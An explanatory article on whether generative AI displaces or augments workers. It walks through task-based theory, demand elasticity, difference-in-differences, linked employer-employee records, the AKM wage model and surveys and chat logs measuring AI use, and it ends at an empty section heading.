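# Does generative AI displace workers or make them more productive? What linked worker and firm records show

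## What are displacement and augmentation, and how can both happen at once?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or sound in response to a plain-language request. It reached the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022, and people now use it at work to draft, summarise, program and analyse. Economists call its effect displacement when AI does work that people did, so that the same output needs fewer people or hours. They call it augmentation when AI raises what a worker produces while the worker keeps doing the job.

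Displacement and augmentation can happen at the same firm in the same month, and augmentation can itself lead to job losses. This is possible because generative AI affects jobs through the tasks that make them up.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

An accounting clerk records transactions, reconciles bank statements, looks for discrepancies and compiles tables. AI may take over one of these tasks, speed it up, or add a new task, such as checking the AI's output.

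The standard account of how such changes add up comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). Machines that take over tasks reduce the demand for labour, which is the displacement effect. Lower costs let a firm or industry sell more, and the extra sales raise the demand for labour in the tasks that people still do, which is the productivity effect. New tasks then draw people back into production, which is the reinstatement effect. The net effect on the demand for labour can be positive or negative. A mediocre machine that replaces people but saves hardly any money is worse for employment than a brilliant one, because it displaces just as many people and brings almost no extra sales.

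New tasks are easy to confuse with more of the old ones. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, use electricians to show the difference. An electric cable stripper helps an electrician finish sooner, while a cable-laying robot replaces the electrician's work. Ethernet and fibre optics created installation work that required knowledge electricians had not needed before. Of the three, only the last clearly makes human expertise more valuable. New tasks matter a great deal over decades, since more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. Generative AI still seems to be creating few of them. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, cites Danish survey results in which about 8% of chatbot users reported entirely new tasks, and 17% did where the employer actively promoted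 the tools.

Whether AI removes a task from a job or only helps with it depends partly on how much it costs a firm to split the job up. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, model a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. In a weak bundle, splitting costs little, so AI does its task alone and the person keeps a narrower job. Firms then need fewer people if lower prices don't increase demand much. In a strong bundle, splitting is expensive, so the person keeps the whole job and AI improves the work.

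Travel agents experienced some displacement and some augmentation. Garicano notes in *The task is not the job*, an essay in the newsletter Silicon Continent, that their employment in the United States is more than 60% below its dot-com peak, because booking a flight was easy to separate from the rest of the agent's job. Yet average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano attributes this to the remaining agents moving upmarket. That may well be right, but the average would also rise if the worst-paid people left and nobody got a raise. Distinguishing the two explanations requires linked records, which follow the same worker from employer to employer.

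Clients on freelance marketplaces buy something close to single tasks, so this kind of sorting ought to appear there early. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compares what people use ChatGPT for with the jobs clients post on Upwork. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings for content writing, a very common use of ChatGPT, fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Postings for video and animation, a much rarer use, grew by about a third relative to the marketplace. Categories with heavier ChatGPT use tended to lose share of postings and those with lighter use tended to gain it, a pattern that held for 43 of 63 categories of work but not for the other 20. The data don't link individual ChatGPT users to Upwork clients, so nobody can check whether a client who stopped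 posting writing jobs was now using ChatGPT to write the copy.

AI can also augment one worker while displacing another. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that task bundling can preserve a senior job while eliminating the less expert role that used to handle the automated task. For example, a lawyer who once gave contract review to a trainee might now give it to AI. This augments the lawyer, who gets through more cases, and displaces the trainee, whom the firm no longer hires.

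### A worked example

The algebra of the productivity effect is short, and Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, sets it out. Let an industry employ L workers who each produce A units, so that output is A × L. Competition keeps the price equal to labour cost per unit, w/A, where w is the wage. When A rises, the price falls in step. Buyers respond according to the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is constant, sales vary with A to the power e. The number of workers needed is sales divided by A, which gives

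L ∝ A^(e − 1)

Now let AI raise A by 10%. The price falls by 9.1%, and the rest depends on e.

| Elasticity e | Change in output | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +4.9% | −4.7% |
| 1 | +10% | 0 |
| 2 | +21% | +10% |

Every worker in this industry has become more productive and still does the same job, which is augmentation by any definition. Even so, the industry loses nearly one job in twenty in the first row. In the last row, it adds jobs with the same tool and the same gain per worker.

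Elasticities also fall as a market fills up. Bessen's rough estimates for American cotton cloth are 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995; for steel, they are 3.49 in 1860 and 0.16 in 1982. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the mills hired more workers. Once most people had the cloth they wanted, further productivity gains cut jobs. It seems quite possible that some of the services AI now makes cheaper are early in this process and others late in it, in which case a single number for "the effect of AI on jobs" would not mean much.

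The formula applies only while people remain part of production. If AI does the whole job, extra demand for the product creates no demand for workers. Bessen found that this was rare in the past. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 American census, only elevator operators disappeared largely because of automation. But he limited his argument to the next ten or twenty years, partly because AI might later replace many more occupations completely, and AI has improved a lot since he wrote.

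The example also leaves out several things. Firms may keep part of the saving as profit. If they pass on only half of it (measured in logarithms) in lower prices, employment moves with A^(0.5e − 1), and an elasticity of 2 only keeps employment level. Wages, which the example holds fixed, may rise with productivity and limit the fall in price, and AI costs money. The example also assumes that all workers do identical work, so it can't show one group gaining at another's expense. The elasticity that one firm faces is usually larger than its industry's, because a firm that cuts its price takes customers from its rivals. An adopting firm can therefore grow while its industry loses jobs.

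### How firms adjust, and what "job loss" means

If a firm needs fewer hours of some kind of work, it can reduce headcount by hiring fewer people (the hiring margin) or through more departures and dismissals (the separation margin). It can also keep everyone and cut hours, hold down pay, or change the mix of tasks. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) distinguishes between shifting hiring away from exposed jobs and redesigning the tasks within jobs. Headcount data can capture the shift in hiring but not the redesign of tasks.

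*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for positions. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, 21.6 fewer people end up in work, 13.0 because of reduced hiring and 8.6 because of layoffs. At an elasticity of 2, layoffs account for more of the loss than reduced hiring. At 4, unemployment rises by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 7.2 points at 1.5. People lose work even though these elasticities are above Bessen's break-even point of one, presumably because the AI fills positions itself instead of raising each person's output. These results are simulated, not measured, but they suggest that counting only layoffs could miss more than half of the loss.

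Pay can move in the opposite direction to employment, so job counts alone don't show whether workers benefited. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American occupations that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Among accounting clerks, computers took over mostly the simpler tasks. The remaining work was harder and fewer people could do it, so employment fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million while average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. Among stock and inventory clerks, computers took over the more expert tasks and left the counting and shelving. More people qualified for the work, and employment rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million while pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. The paper acknowledges another possible explanation for the accounting clerks' results, which is that demand for their output reached its limit.

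"Job loss" in a headline may therefore refer to a dismissal, a post that a firm never filled, or a relative decline, in which one group merely grows more slowly than another. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) shows how far a relative decline can be from a loss. It uses résumés and job adverts to work out which AI applications American firms adopted between 2010 and 2023 (so mostly before generative AI), and how closely these matched the tasks of each occupation in the firm. Its measure of exposure therefore reflects AI that the employer had adopted, whereas exposure scores usually rate what AI could do or speed up in an occupation, whether or not anyone uses it.

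An increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's average exposure to AI cut its share of the firm's employment by about 14%. When AI affected some of an occupation's tasks much more than others, workers could shift their effort to the less affected tasks, and an increase of one standard deviation in this unevenness raised the share by 8%. On balance, highly exposed occupations shrank by about 3.5% relative to the least exposed ones in the same firm. But firms that used AI also grew faster, and exposed jobs are more common in those firms. Including that growth, Hampole and colleagues estimate that the most exposed jobs slightly increased their share of employment across the economy, because the productivity effect more than offset the displacement within firms.

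### Comparing changes

Many studies of AI and employment report relative changes because they use difference-in-differences. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) defines the estimate as the change in outcomes for the treated group minus the change for the untreated group. Suppose two groups of firms each employ 100 people in total at the start of a year. The group that adopts AI ends the year with 106 people, and the group that doesn't ends with 110. The estimate is 6 − 10 = −4, a relative loss of four workers, even though the adopting group added staff.

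Economists often do the subtraction in natural logarithms, which turns proportional changes into differences. Here ln(1.06) is 0.058 and ln(1.10) is 0.095, so the estimate is −0.037, or −3.7 log points. A log point is a change of 0.01 in a natural logarithm. Log points and percentages are nearly equal for small changes. In this example, the adopters end the year 3.6% smaller than they would have been if they had grown at the other group's rate. The gap is wider for large changes, such as the rise in the accounting clerks' pay, which was 33 log points, or 39%.

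To blame AI for the 3.7 log points, one must assume that without it both groups would have grown at the same rate. This is the parallel trends assumption, and nobody can test it directly, because nobody observes the adopters' year without AI. What researchers can do is look at earlier years for a pre-trend, a gap that was already opening or closing. Say that in the year before adoption the first group grew by 1% and the second by 5%. That is a gap of −3.9 log points with no AI involved. In the notation of *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (2026), the gap observed in the year of treatment is

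U = U(0) + τ

where U(0) is the gap that would have opened anyway and τ is the effect of the treatment. The data supply only the sum. If the old gap of −3.9 would have continued, τ is +0.2 log points, and AI did next to nothing. A clean record before adoption is reassuring without being proof, since something else may strike the adopters in the very year they adopt.

This worry matters in practice because of selection into adoption, meaning that firms that choose AI already differ from those that do not. Hampole and colleagues found that firms that used AI heavily tended to be larger and more productive, and to pay higher wages. To address this, they predicted each firm's AI staffing from the growth of AI staff at the other firms it usually hires from. That works only if a firm's hiring network is unrelated to how much it stands to gain from AI, which one could reasonably doubt.

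Baker and colleagues add two conditions. The first is that the treatment must have no effect before it starts, which fails if a firm freezes recruitment six months before its AI system arrives. The second is that one unit's treatment must not affect another unit's outcome. Competition makes this likely to fail here. If adopters win customers from the comparison firms, and those firms cut staff as a result, subtracting the comparison firms' change makes the effect of AI on adopters' employment look more positive than it is.

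## What do linked worker and firm records show that separate records cannot?

Ordinary statistics rarely show whether firms that adopt AI gain at their rivals' expense. A household survey counts the people in each occupation, and a business survey gives the share of firms that use AI, but neither gives the number of jobs at those firms. Linked employer–employee data ("linked records") use stable identifiers to match workers to their employers over time. Researchers can use them to compare headcount at adopters and other firms, and to find out what happened to the people who left.

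### Building the records

Every quarter, American employers report what they paid each employee to their state, which needs the information to run unemployment insurance. The states share these reports with the Census Bureau, whose Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics programme (LEHD) turns them into linked records. According to the bureau's *Employment History Files*, the guide to the programme's job tables, a basic row holds a person key, an employer key, a year and the pay for each of four quarters.

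Each Social Security number is replaced by a unique person key, so a researcher can follow someone from job to job without learning their identity. The employer key identifies a tax account in a single state, so a company with staff in ten states has at least ten keys. AI adoption is usually a company's decision, so a researcher studying it has to use a further file to group the accounts by company. The exact workplace is often estimated, because only employers in Minnesota report it. For other employers with several sites, the Census Bureau draws a site ten times for each worker, favouring large sites and sites near the worker's home. A worker with a 60% chance of being at site A and a 20% chance each of being at B and C might get six draws for A and two for each of the others.

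The U.S. Census Bureau's *Individual Characteristics Files* add workers' age, sex, birthplace, race and education to the LEHD records, although the bureau has to estimate education for about 85% of workers. LEHD covers more than 95% of American employment, according to the bureau's *LEHD Snapshot Documentation, Release S2021_R2022Q4* (2022). Its main weakness for studying AI is that it includes each employer's industry but not workers' occupations, as Beech (2026) points out in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*. If a bank replaces half its clerks with the same number of software engineers, its headcount in LEHD doesn't change.

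The Danish records are richer. Danish employers must report pay to the tax authorities at least once a month, and Statistics Denmark links each job to a workplace through its business register (Statistics Denmark, *Statistical processing*). *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses the resulting monthly register, which goes back to 2008 and contains earnings, hours, occupation and industry for every job. Hours matter because without them a pay cut looks the same as a shorter working week. Statistics Denmark estimates hours when an employer leaves them out or reports an implausible number, which now affects less than 5% of hours in most cases.

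The Danish register can be linked to other registers through a personal identity number, which gives each worker's age, sex and wealth, and an employer number, which gives company accounts with annual revenue. Humlum and Vestergaard could see who worked where in every month up to December 2024, but the accounts they had stopped in 2022, so they could not see how much firms sold once chatbots had spread.

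Neither country's payroll records include AI use, so researchers have to add it from surveys. Humlum and Vestergaard chose 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. For each occupation, they drew workplaces at random and invited the relevant workers there, 115,000 people in each of two rounds in late 2023 and late 2024. About 25,000 gave complete answers each time. The invitations went out by identity number, so the researchers can link every answer to the register, which also contains the respondents' colleagues, including those who have since left. They can therefore classify a workplace from a few answers and follow everyone there. They know an employer's AI policy only through what its staff believe it to be, though colleagues' answers agree closely.

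The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI in two surveys, but Beech reports that neither is linked to LEHD. In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026) instead linked one of the surveys, the Annual Business Survey, to W-2 forms, on which employers report each employee's annual pay for tax purposes. W-2 forms don't list occupations, so they took those from a household survey that covered only about 16% of the forms.

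### Two worlds with the same totals

Suppose an industry has 1,000 junior jobs, half of them at firms that adopt AI during the year. At the end of the year, it has 950. Here are two ways this could have happened.

| Junior jobs (invented numbers) | Start of year | End of year, first world | End of year, second world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopt AI | 500 | 450 | 530 |
| Other firms | 500 | 500 | 420 |
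| Whole industry | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |

In both worlds, employment statistics show junior jobs falling from 1,000 to 950, and a survey of AI use shows the same share of adopters. Someone who saw only these two sources would see AI spreading and might well conclude that adopters were cutting junior jobs, which is true only in the first world.

Joining each job to its employer shows how the two worlds differ. In a difference-in-differences comparison, adopters are 10.5 log points behind the other firms in the first world and 23.3 log points ahead in the second.

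The first world looks like displacement, provided the adopters weren't already shrinking. The second has more than one possible explanation. Perhaps AI let the adopters cut prices and win customers, and the other firms lost 80 jobs as a result. In that case AI reduced employment in the industry by 50 jobs, as in the first world, even though comparing adopters with other firms makes it look as if AI created jobs. Or perhaps the other firms lost a big client for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case AI may not have eliminated any jobs. Linked records rule out the possibility that adopters cut junior jobs on balance, but they can't, on their own, show which of the other two explanations is right.

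Humlum and Vestergaard call AI's unseen effect on the comparison firms the "missing intercept". As one check for it, they repeat the analysis for workers, workplaces and whole occupations. In the second invented world, adopting workplaces would grow while junior jobs as a whole shrank, a mismatch that would suggest something was happening at the other firms.

### Following the missing jobs

Suppose the adopters in the first world normally hire 100 juniors a year and lose 100, of whom 80 soon appear on another payroll and 20 don't. Headcount could fall from 500 to 450 in at least three ways.

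| Adopters in the first world (invented numbers) | Join | Leave | Leavers on another payroll | Leavers on no payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Fewer hires | 50 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Dismissals | 100 | 150 | 80 | 70 |
| Moves to firms in other industries | 100 | 150 | 130 | 20 |

If firms that adopt AI hire fewer people, nobody loses a job. Payroll records can't identify the 50 people they would otherwise have hired, because those people never joined. Researchers can only compare whole groups, such as how quickly this year's graduates find work compared with last year's. If the firms dismiss 50 people instead, linked records can show how long each of them goes without a payroll job. If workers move to other firms, they may have left for better offers or because they expected job cuts, and their pay in the new job gives some indication of which.

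The number of junior jobs can also fall without anyone leaving. If the adopters promote 50 juniors and don't replace them, everyone is still on the payroll but there are 50 fewer junior jobs. In studies that define juniors by age, the number of juniors can also fall as workers grow out of the age group, even if they keep their jobs.

*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses published LEHD tables on hires and separations to study workers aged 22 to 24. It traces the fall in their employment in the most exposed industries mainly to fewer hires, which a headcount alone couldn't show. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because hires were being divided by a smaller workforce. For example, a firm that hires 100 people a year into a staff of 500, and later 90 into a staff of 450, has a hiring rate of 20% both times. The tables break hires down by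 industry and state but not by whether the employer uses AI, so they can't be used to tell the first invented world from the second.

Payroll records also don't show why someone left. In LEHD, a separation is a quarter with pay followed by a quarter without, which could be a dismissal, a resignation or a retirement. Chequer and colleagues use low earnings as a stand-in for layoffs, which seems reasonable but will also include people who chose to work less. Quarterly records also miss short spells out of work. Someone who leaves one firm at the end of January and joins another in March has pay from both in the first quarter, while monthly records would show no pay in February.

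When a company restructures, the tax account that identifies it in the records often changes, so its entire staff seems to leave one employer and join another. To correct for this, the U.S. Census Bureau looks for large groups of workers who move together between two accounts. If the move fits its rules for a reorganisation, it treats each person's job as continuous. This matters for studying AI because a company may well reorganise around the time it adopts a new technology, and without the correction it would appear to have dismissed all its staff.

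A study is less likely to mislead if it selects workers by where they worked before AI arrived. Humlum and Vestergaard follow people who were at a workplace before there were chatbots, whom they call incumbents, and measure their hours whether they stay or leave. A study of current staff alone would miss anyone the firm had dismissed. If those people were low-paid, average pay would rise and AI would appear to have benefited the workforce.

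### Telling a raise from a better-paying employer

Following the same people solves the problem with the travel agents' average pay, which could have risen because the worst-paid left. It leaves another. A worker's pay may rise because the worker has moved to a firm that pays everyone more. Economists separate the two with a model that John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis introduced in 1999, or AKM for short. In the standard form that *TWICE* (2026), a paper on estimating wages, sets out, it is

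ln w(i,t) = α(i) + ψ(j) + x(i,t)β + ε(i,t)

where w(i,t) is the pay of worker i in year t and j is the firm where the worker is employed that year. The worker effect α(i) is the part of pay that goes with the person to any employer. The firm effect ψ(j) is the part that firm j pays to anyone who works there. The term x(i,t)β covers age and the general movement of wages, and ε(i,t) is whatever is left over.

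The model needs people who change jobs. As *Estimating Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) explains, if everyone stayed at the same firm, high pay could reflect either a high worker effect or a high firm effect. One could add 10 log points to a firm's effect and subtract 10 from the effect of each of its workers, and the equation would fit exactly as well. When someone moves from firm 1 to firm 2, however, the worker effect cancels out of the change in pay:

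change in ln w = ψ(2) − ψ(1) + change in xβ + change in ε

Across many movers, the leftover changes should average out to about zero, leaving the difference between the two firm effects. Researchers can therefore compare two firms only if a chain of movers connects them, possibly through other firms, so they usually work with the largest connected group of firms.

In an invented example, a clerk who earns $20 an hour at firm 1 moves to firm 2, which has adopted AI and pays $23, a rise of 15%, or 14 log points. Before firm 2 adopted AI, people who moved there from firm 1 typically gained 9 log points on top of general wage growth. General wage growth and an extra year of experience together add 3. The remaining 2 log points may be due to AI, a slightly better job title, or luck. Someone who saw only the clerk's two payslips could easily credit AI with the whole 15%.

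Such mistakes are likely because adopters tend to be better-paying firms, as Hampole and colleagues found. *Firm Wage Effects* (Kline 2024), a review of this literature, reports that high-wage firms are generally larger, more productive, and more prone to outsourcing and mass layoffs. A layoff at an adopter might therefore have happened even if the firm had not adopted AI. Earnings growth can be similarly separated into a part explained by occupation and a remainder. Danish chatbot users who changed occupation had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed people, and Humlum and Vestergaard attribute about 3 of those points to the higher usual pay of the new occupations.

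AKM depends on two assumptions, and AI could plausibly break both. The first, exogenous mobility, is that workers' moves between firms are unrelated to the part of their pay that the model leaves unexplained. Suppose a marketing assistant becomes unusually good with AI tools, and a rival firm offers a raise to hire the assistant away for that reason. The raise reflects a new skill, but the model would attribute it to the rival's firm effect. The second, additivity, is that a firm pays the same percentage premium to all its workers. A law firm that adopts AI and then gives large raises to its experienced lawyers but none to its paralegals would violate this assumption.

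Researchers can test additivity by comparing pay changes across moves. If moving from firm A to firm B raises pay by 5 log points and moving from B to C raises it by another 5, then moving directly from A to C should raise it by 10, and moving from C back to A should lower it by 10. Kline examines how closely actual pay changes fit such restrictions. *Do Firm Effects Add Up?* (2026), which uses records from the Veneto region of Italy, distinguishes between firm effects that describe changes in movers' pay and firm effects that can be interpreted as causal, which requires additional conditions.

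Having few movers biases the estimates even when the assumptions hold. If only one person connects two firms, that person's good or bad luck becomes part of the estimated difference between them, which makes firms appear to differ more than they do. In *What is a Labor Market?* (2023), firm effects explained 16% of the variation in log earnings. Replacing firms with whole labour markets, partly to avoid this bias, reduced the share to 1.2%. Some of that drop presumably reflects pay differences between firms in the same market, but 16% was probably too high.

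The standard model also assumes that a firm's effect on pay is constant over time, a limitation that matters more for AI than for most subjects. If AI led a firm to pay everyone more from 2024 onwards, the model would combine the years before and after into one estimate. Estimating a separate effect for each firm in each year avoids this, but it needs enough movers to connect all those firm-years. Chequer and colleagues instead use linked records that include occupations to compare exposed and less exposed employees of the same firm in the same year, so anything the firm does for all its staff cancels out of the comparison.

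### What each account predicts

Pay is the hardest outcome to interpret, because AI could raise or lower it under almost any account of AI's effects. Humlum and Vestergaard give several reasons. If workers learn to use a chatbot without their employer's help, other firms should be willing to pay for that skill, and in a competitive market the workers' pay should rise. If the employer paid for the tool and the training, it may keep the gain. AI may lower pay by taking over the more valuable part of a job, or it may make the work more pleasant, so that people stay without a raise. Where a collective agreement sets pay, a worker's productivity may not affect it for years.

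Researchers can more easily tell a slump from displacement if they have revenue data. Both can reduce headcount, but in a slump sales fall as well. Without revenue data, researchers have to compare firms that adopt AI with similar firms in the same market.

Displacement and augmentation can be hard to tell apart even with complete linked records. One law firm's AI might review contracts by itself, while another's helps each lawyer review them twice as fast. If clients want only a little more legal work at the lower price, both firms will hire fewer people, sell slightly more and produce more per head. By the definitions used so far, the first case is displacement and the second is augmentation with weak demand. A researcher couldn't distinguish them from payroll and revenue, and would have to ask the lawyers what work they now do.

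The table shows the patterns at adopting firms, except where it mentions rivals. A question mark means that the account is compatible with more than one direction.

| Account | Hires | Separations | Pay of those who stay | Output | Later jobs of those who leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement through fewer hires | Down | Little change | ? | Steady or up | As before; people never hired don't appear |
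| Displacement through dismissals | Steady or down | Up | ? | Steady or up | More time without pay; pay in next job ? |
| Augmentation, strong demand | Up | Steady or down | ? | Up by more than output per worker | As before or better |
| Augmentation, weak demand | Down ? | Up ? (either or both) | ? | Up by less than output per worker | ? |
| Adopters win rivals' customers | Up; down at rivals | Little change; up at rivals ? | ? | Up; down at rivals | Some of the rivals' leavers join adopters ? |
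| Slump unrelated to AI | Down | ? (more dismissals, fewer resignations) | Steady or down | Down | More time without pay |
| Stronger firms choose AI | Already higher before adoption | ? | Already higher before adoption | Already growing before adoption | ? |

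## How is AI use at work measured, and how much is there?

Nearly every prediction in that table concerns firms that adopt AI, so testing one requires knowing which firms have adopted it. Measures of AI use at work in the US vary widely. People use generative AI in about 6% of their work hours, and about a quarter of firms use some form of AI. In a survey of executives that Allen (2026) describes in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, the firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the workforce. These figures differ partly because they count different things (hours, firms and workers), but there is also real disagreement between the measures.

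### Exposure scores

Exposure scores need no data on actual use, so researchers can give one to every occupation. Eloundou and colleagues published the best-known version in 2024. They took a US government list of the tasks in each occupation and sorted the tasks into three groups. For a task in group E1, a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could at least halve the time needed without lowering quality. For a task in E2, it could do so only with extra software built around it. Everything else goes in E0. The usual score for an occupation is

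exposure = E1 + 0.5 × E2

where E1 and E2 are the shares of its tasks in those groups. Take an invented occupation with ten tasks, of which two are in E1, six in E2 and two in E0. Its exposure is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Ignoring E2 would give 0.2 and counting it in full would give 0.8, so a guess about add-on software decides whether this job looks barely exposed or heavily exposed.

The 50% threshold also discards information. A task that AI cuts from 60 minutes to 35 is rated E0, the same as a task that AI can't help with at all. A task rated E1 could be one that AI takes over or one that a person still does, only faster, so a high score is not evidence of displacement.

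In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) checked the scores against actual use. They used their Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. Employed respondents see the ten most important tasks in their occupation and report which ones they do and which of those they regularly use generative AI for. The usual version of the Eloundou score explains 40% of the differences in use between occupations. The version that counts E2 in full explains 50%, and the one that ignores E2 explains under 5%. Other researchers' scores explain from less than 1% to 53% of the differences.

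Exposure scores are much worse at predicting which individuals use AI. The best Eloundou version explains about 8% of the differences in AI use between workers, and even a worker's exact occupation explains only 18%. A study that compares "exposed" with "unexposed" occupations therefore has many non-users in its exposed group, so it will tend to understate any effect AI has on the people who use it. The original scores are also based on the abilities of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Bick and colleagues cite later research in which the same method, applied to newer models, gave notably different scores.

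### Chat logs

The companies that run chatbots can observe use directly. For its Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic samples conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and uses a model to match each one to a task on the government list. Researchers at OpenAI and Microsoft have done much the same with ChatGPT and Copilot.

Logs contain no information about people who don't use the chatbot, so they can't give an adoption rate. They can give each task's share of the chats, but this mixes several things together. In the notation of Bick and colleagues, it is

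c = ω × a × n / C

where ω is the task's share of all work, a is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, n is the number of chats it takes to do the task once, and C is the total number of chats. Suppose that editing is 10% of all work, that 30% of the people who edit use AI, and that they need two chats each time. Programming is 2% of all work, 60% of programmers use AI, and they need twenty chats. Programming then produces four times as many chats as editing, even though there is two and a half times as much AI-assisted editing.

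Matching chats to tasks is also hard, because people rarely mention their occupation to a chatbot. More than 15% of ChatGPT messages are classified under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that the government lists only for occupations with 2.4% of workers. Workers in other occupations edit as part of some other task, such as drafting a contract. The share of use assigned to each task also differs between companies. Across 332 types of task, the correlation between OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares is 0.38, and between Anthropic's and Microsoft's it is 0.08. The OpenAI and Anthropic data in this comparison left out employer accounts, a serious gap in a measure of use at work, though both companies have since released some figures on business customers.

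### One occupation, several ranks

Customer service representatives show how much the choice of measure can matter. Bick and colleagues predicted each occupation's AI use from its exposure, counting E2 in full, and compared the prediction with the use workers reported between August 2025 and May 2026.

| Occupation | Use predicted from exposure | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% |
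| Computer and information research scientists | 55.1% | 87.3% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Chief executives | 52.4% | 79.7% |
| Construction equipment operators | 19.5% | 60.7% |

Of these five occupations, customer service representatives rank first by exposure and fourth by reported use. In Microsoft's logs, "Respond to customer problems or inquiries" accounts for at least 7% of Copilot use, whereas no task makes up more than 4.1% of AI-assisted work in the survey. Presumably many of the people who used Copilot for this task worked in other jobs and had a client to answer.

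The table's figures can be imprecise, since an occupation needed only 20 responses to be included. With a sample that small, the true share behind a reported 60% could easily be 40% or 80%, and the figure for construction equipment operators does look odd. The low use among office staff seems more reliable, because a separate survey by Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, also found that office and administrative workers use AI less than their exposure would suggest.

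Bick and colleagues attribute this to factors such as rigid workflows, limits on the use of confidential data, and weaker computer skills. Another possibility is that worker surveys, which are good at picking up augmentation, miss displacement almost entirely. If a call centre installs a chatbot that answers customers by itself, the remaining representatives could truthfully say that they don't use generative AI, and those who lost their jobs wouldn't be asked, because the question goes only to people in work.

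### What an "automating" chat shows

Anthropic also labels how people use Claude. Roughly, a conversation is automating if the user hands the task over to the model, and augmenting if the user works through it with the model. Some researchers build this split into their measures of exposure. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) describes a measure that gives automating use full weight and augmenting use half weight. On that scale, an occupation where AI helps with every task scores 0.5, the same as one where AI takes over tasks that fill half the working day.

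The label describes how one person and one model divided the work in a conversation. If an accountant pastes in a bank statement and gets back a finished table, the chat counts as automating, but the accountant still has a job and probably moves on to the next client. The log doesn't show who, if anyone, would otherwise have made the table, or how many accountants the firm employs. Conversely, if a lawyer reviews contracts with Claude instead of a trainee, the chat may count as augmenting even though the trainee's job has gone.

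Firms' survey answers suggest that AI replaces worker tasks far more often than it changes headcount. A 2024 study by Bonney and colleagues, quoted in *Impact of AI on the economy*, a post on the blog Healthcare Economist, found in a Census Bureau survey that about 27% of firms using AI had replaced some worker tasks with it, while only about 5% reported any change in employment. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that when the bureau asked about employment again, between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their total employment and 2.0% said it had reduced it. These are shares of firms, and a small share of firms can employ a large share of workers.

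### What workers report

The simplest way to measure AI use at work is to ask people. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a data series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, is based on the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In the third quarter of 2024, 33% of employed adults said yes, and by May 2026 the share was 45%. These figures probably miss some use, since people may not notice AI built into other software, such as automatic writing suggestions.

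The share of workers who use AI depends heavily on what counts as use. In August 2026, the polling company Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% every day.

Surveys with similar questions can also disagree. Bick and colleagues found that 41% of workers used generative AI in late 2025, and Hartley and colleagues found that between 35% and 40% did. But The Washington Times (2026) reports that one in four workers used it on the job in a Federal Reserve household survey from October 2025. Bick and colleagues recruit from an online panel that pays its members to answer, and these members may be quicker than most people to try new software. However, Bick and colleagues' figures for ChatGPT use closely match those of a survey that recruits by postal address. In Europe, *From Exposure to Adoption* uses face-to-face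 interviews from 2024 and finds that 12% of workers in 35 countries used generative AI for their jobs.

Hours give a better idea of how much work involves AI. The share of work hours that Americans spent using generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. The survey behind these figures also asks people who used AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Based on their answers, AI saved 1.4% of all work hours at the end of 2024 and 2.2% by the second quarter of 2026, as Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. In a 40-hour week, the 2026 shares equal two and a half hours of AI use and 52 minutes saved, averaged over all workers, including non-users.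 If the 39% who had used AI in the past week work the same hours as everyone else, they would average more than six hours of use and a little over two hours saved.

Most of the growth in AI use at work seems to come from new users. The share of workers who used AI in the past week rose by about half between November 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, from 26% to 39%, and AI-assisted hours rose only slightly more. The FRED Blog instead concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily.

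The savings figure is the workers' own guess, and they may give too much credit to themselves or to the software. The highest answer is "more than 4" hours, so a programmer whose AI saved twenty hours last week would be in the same bracket as one who saved five. The question therefore can't show whether a small group of workers now saves enormous amounts of time.

### What firms report and pay for

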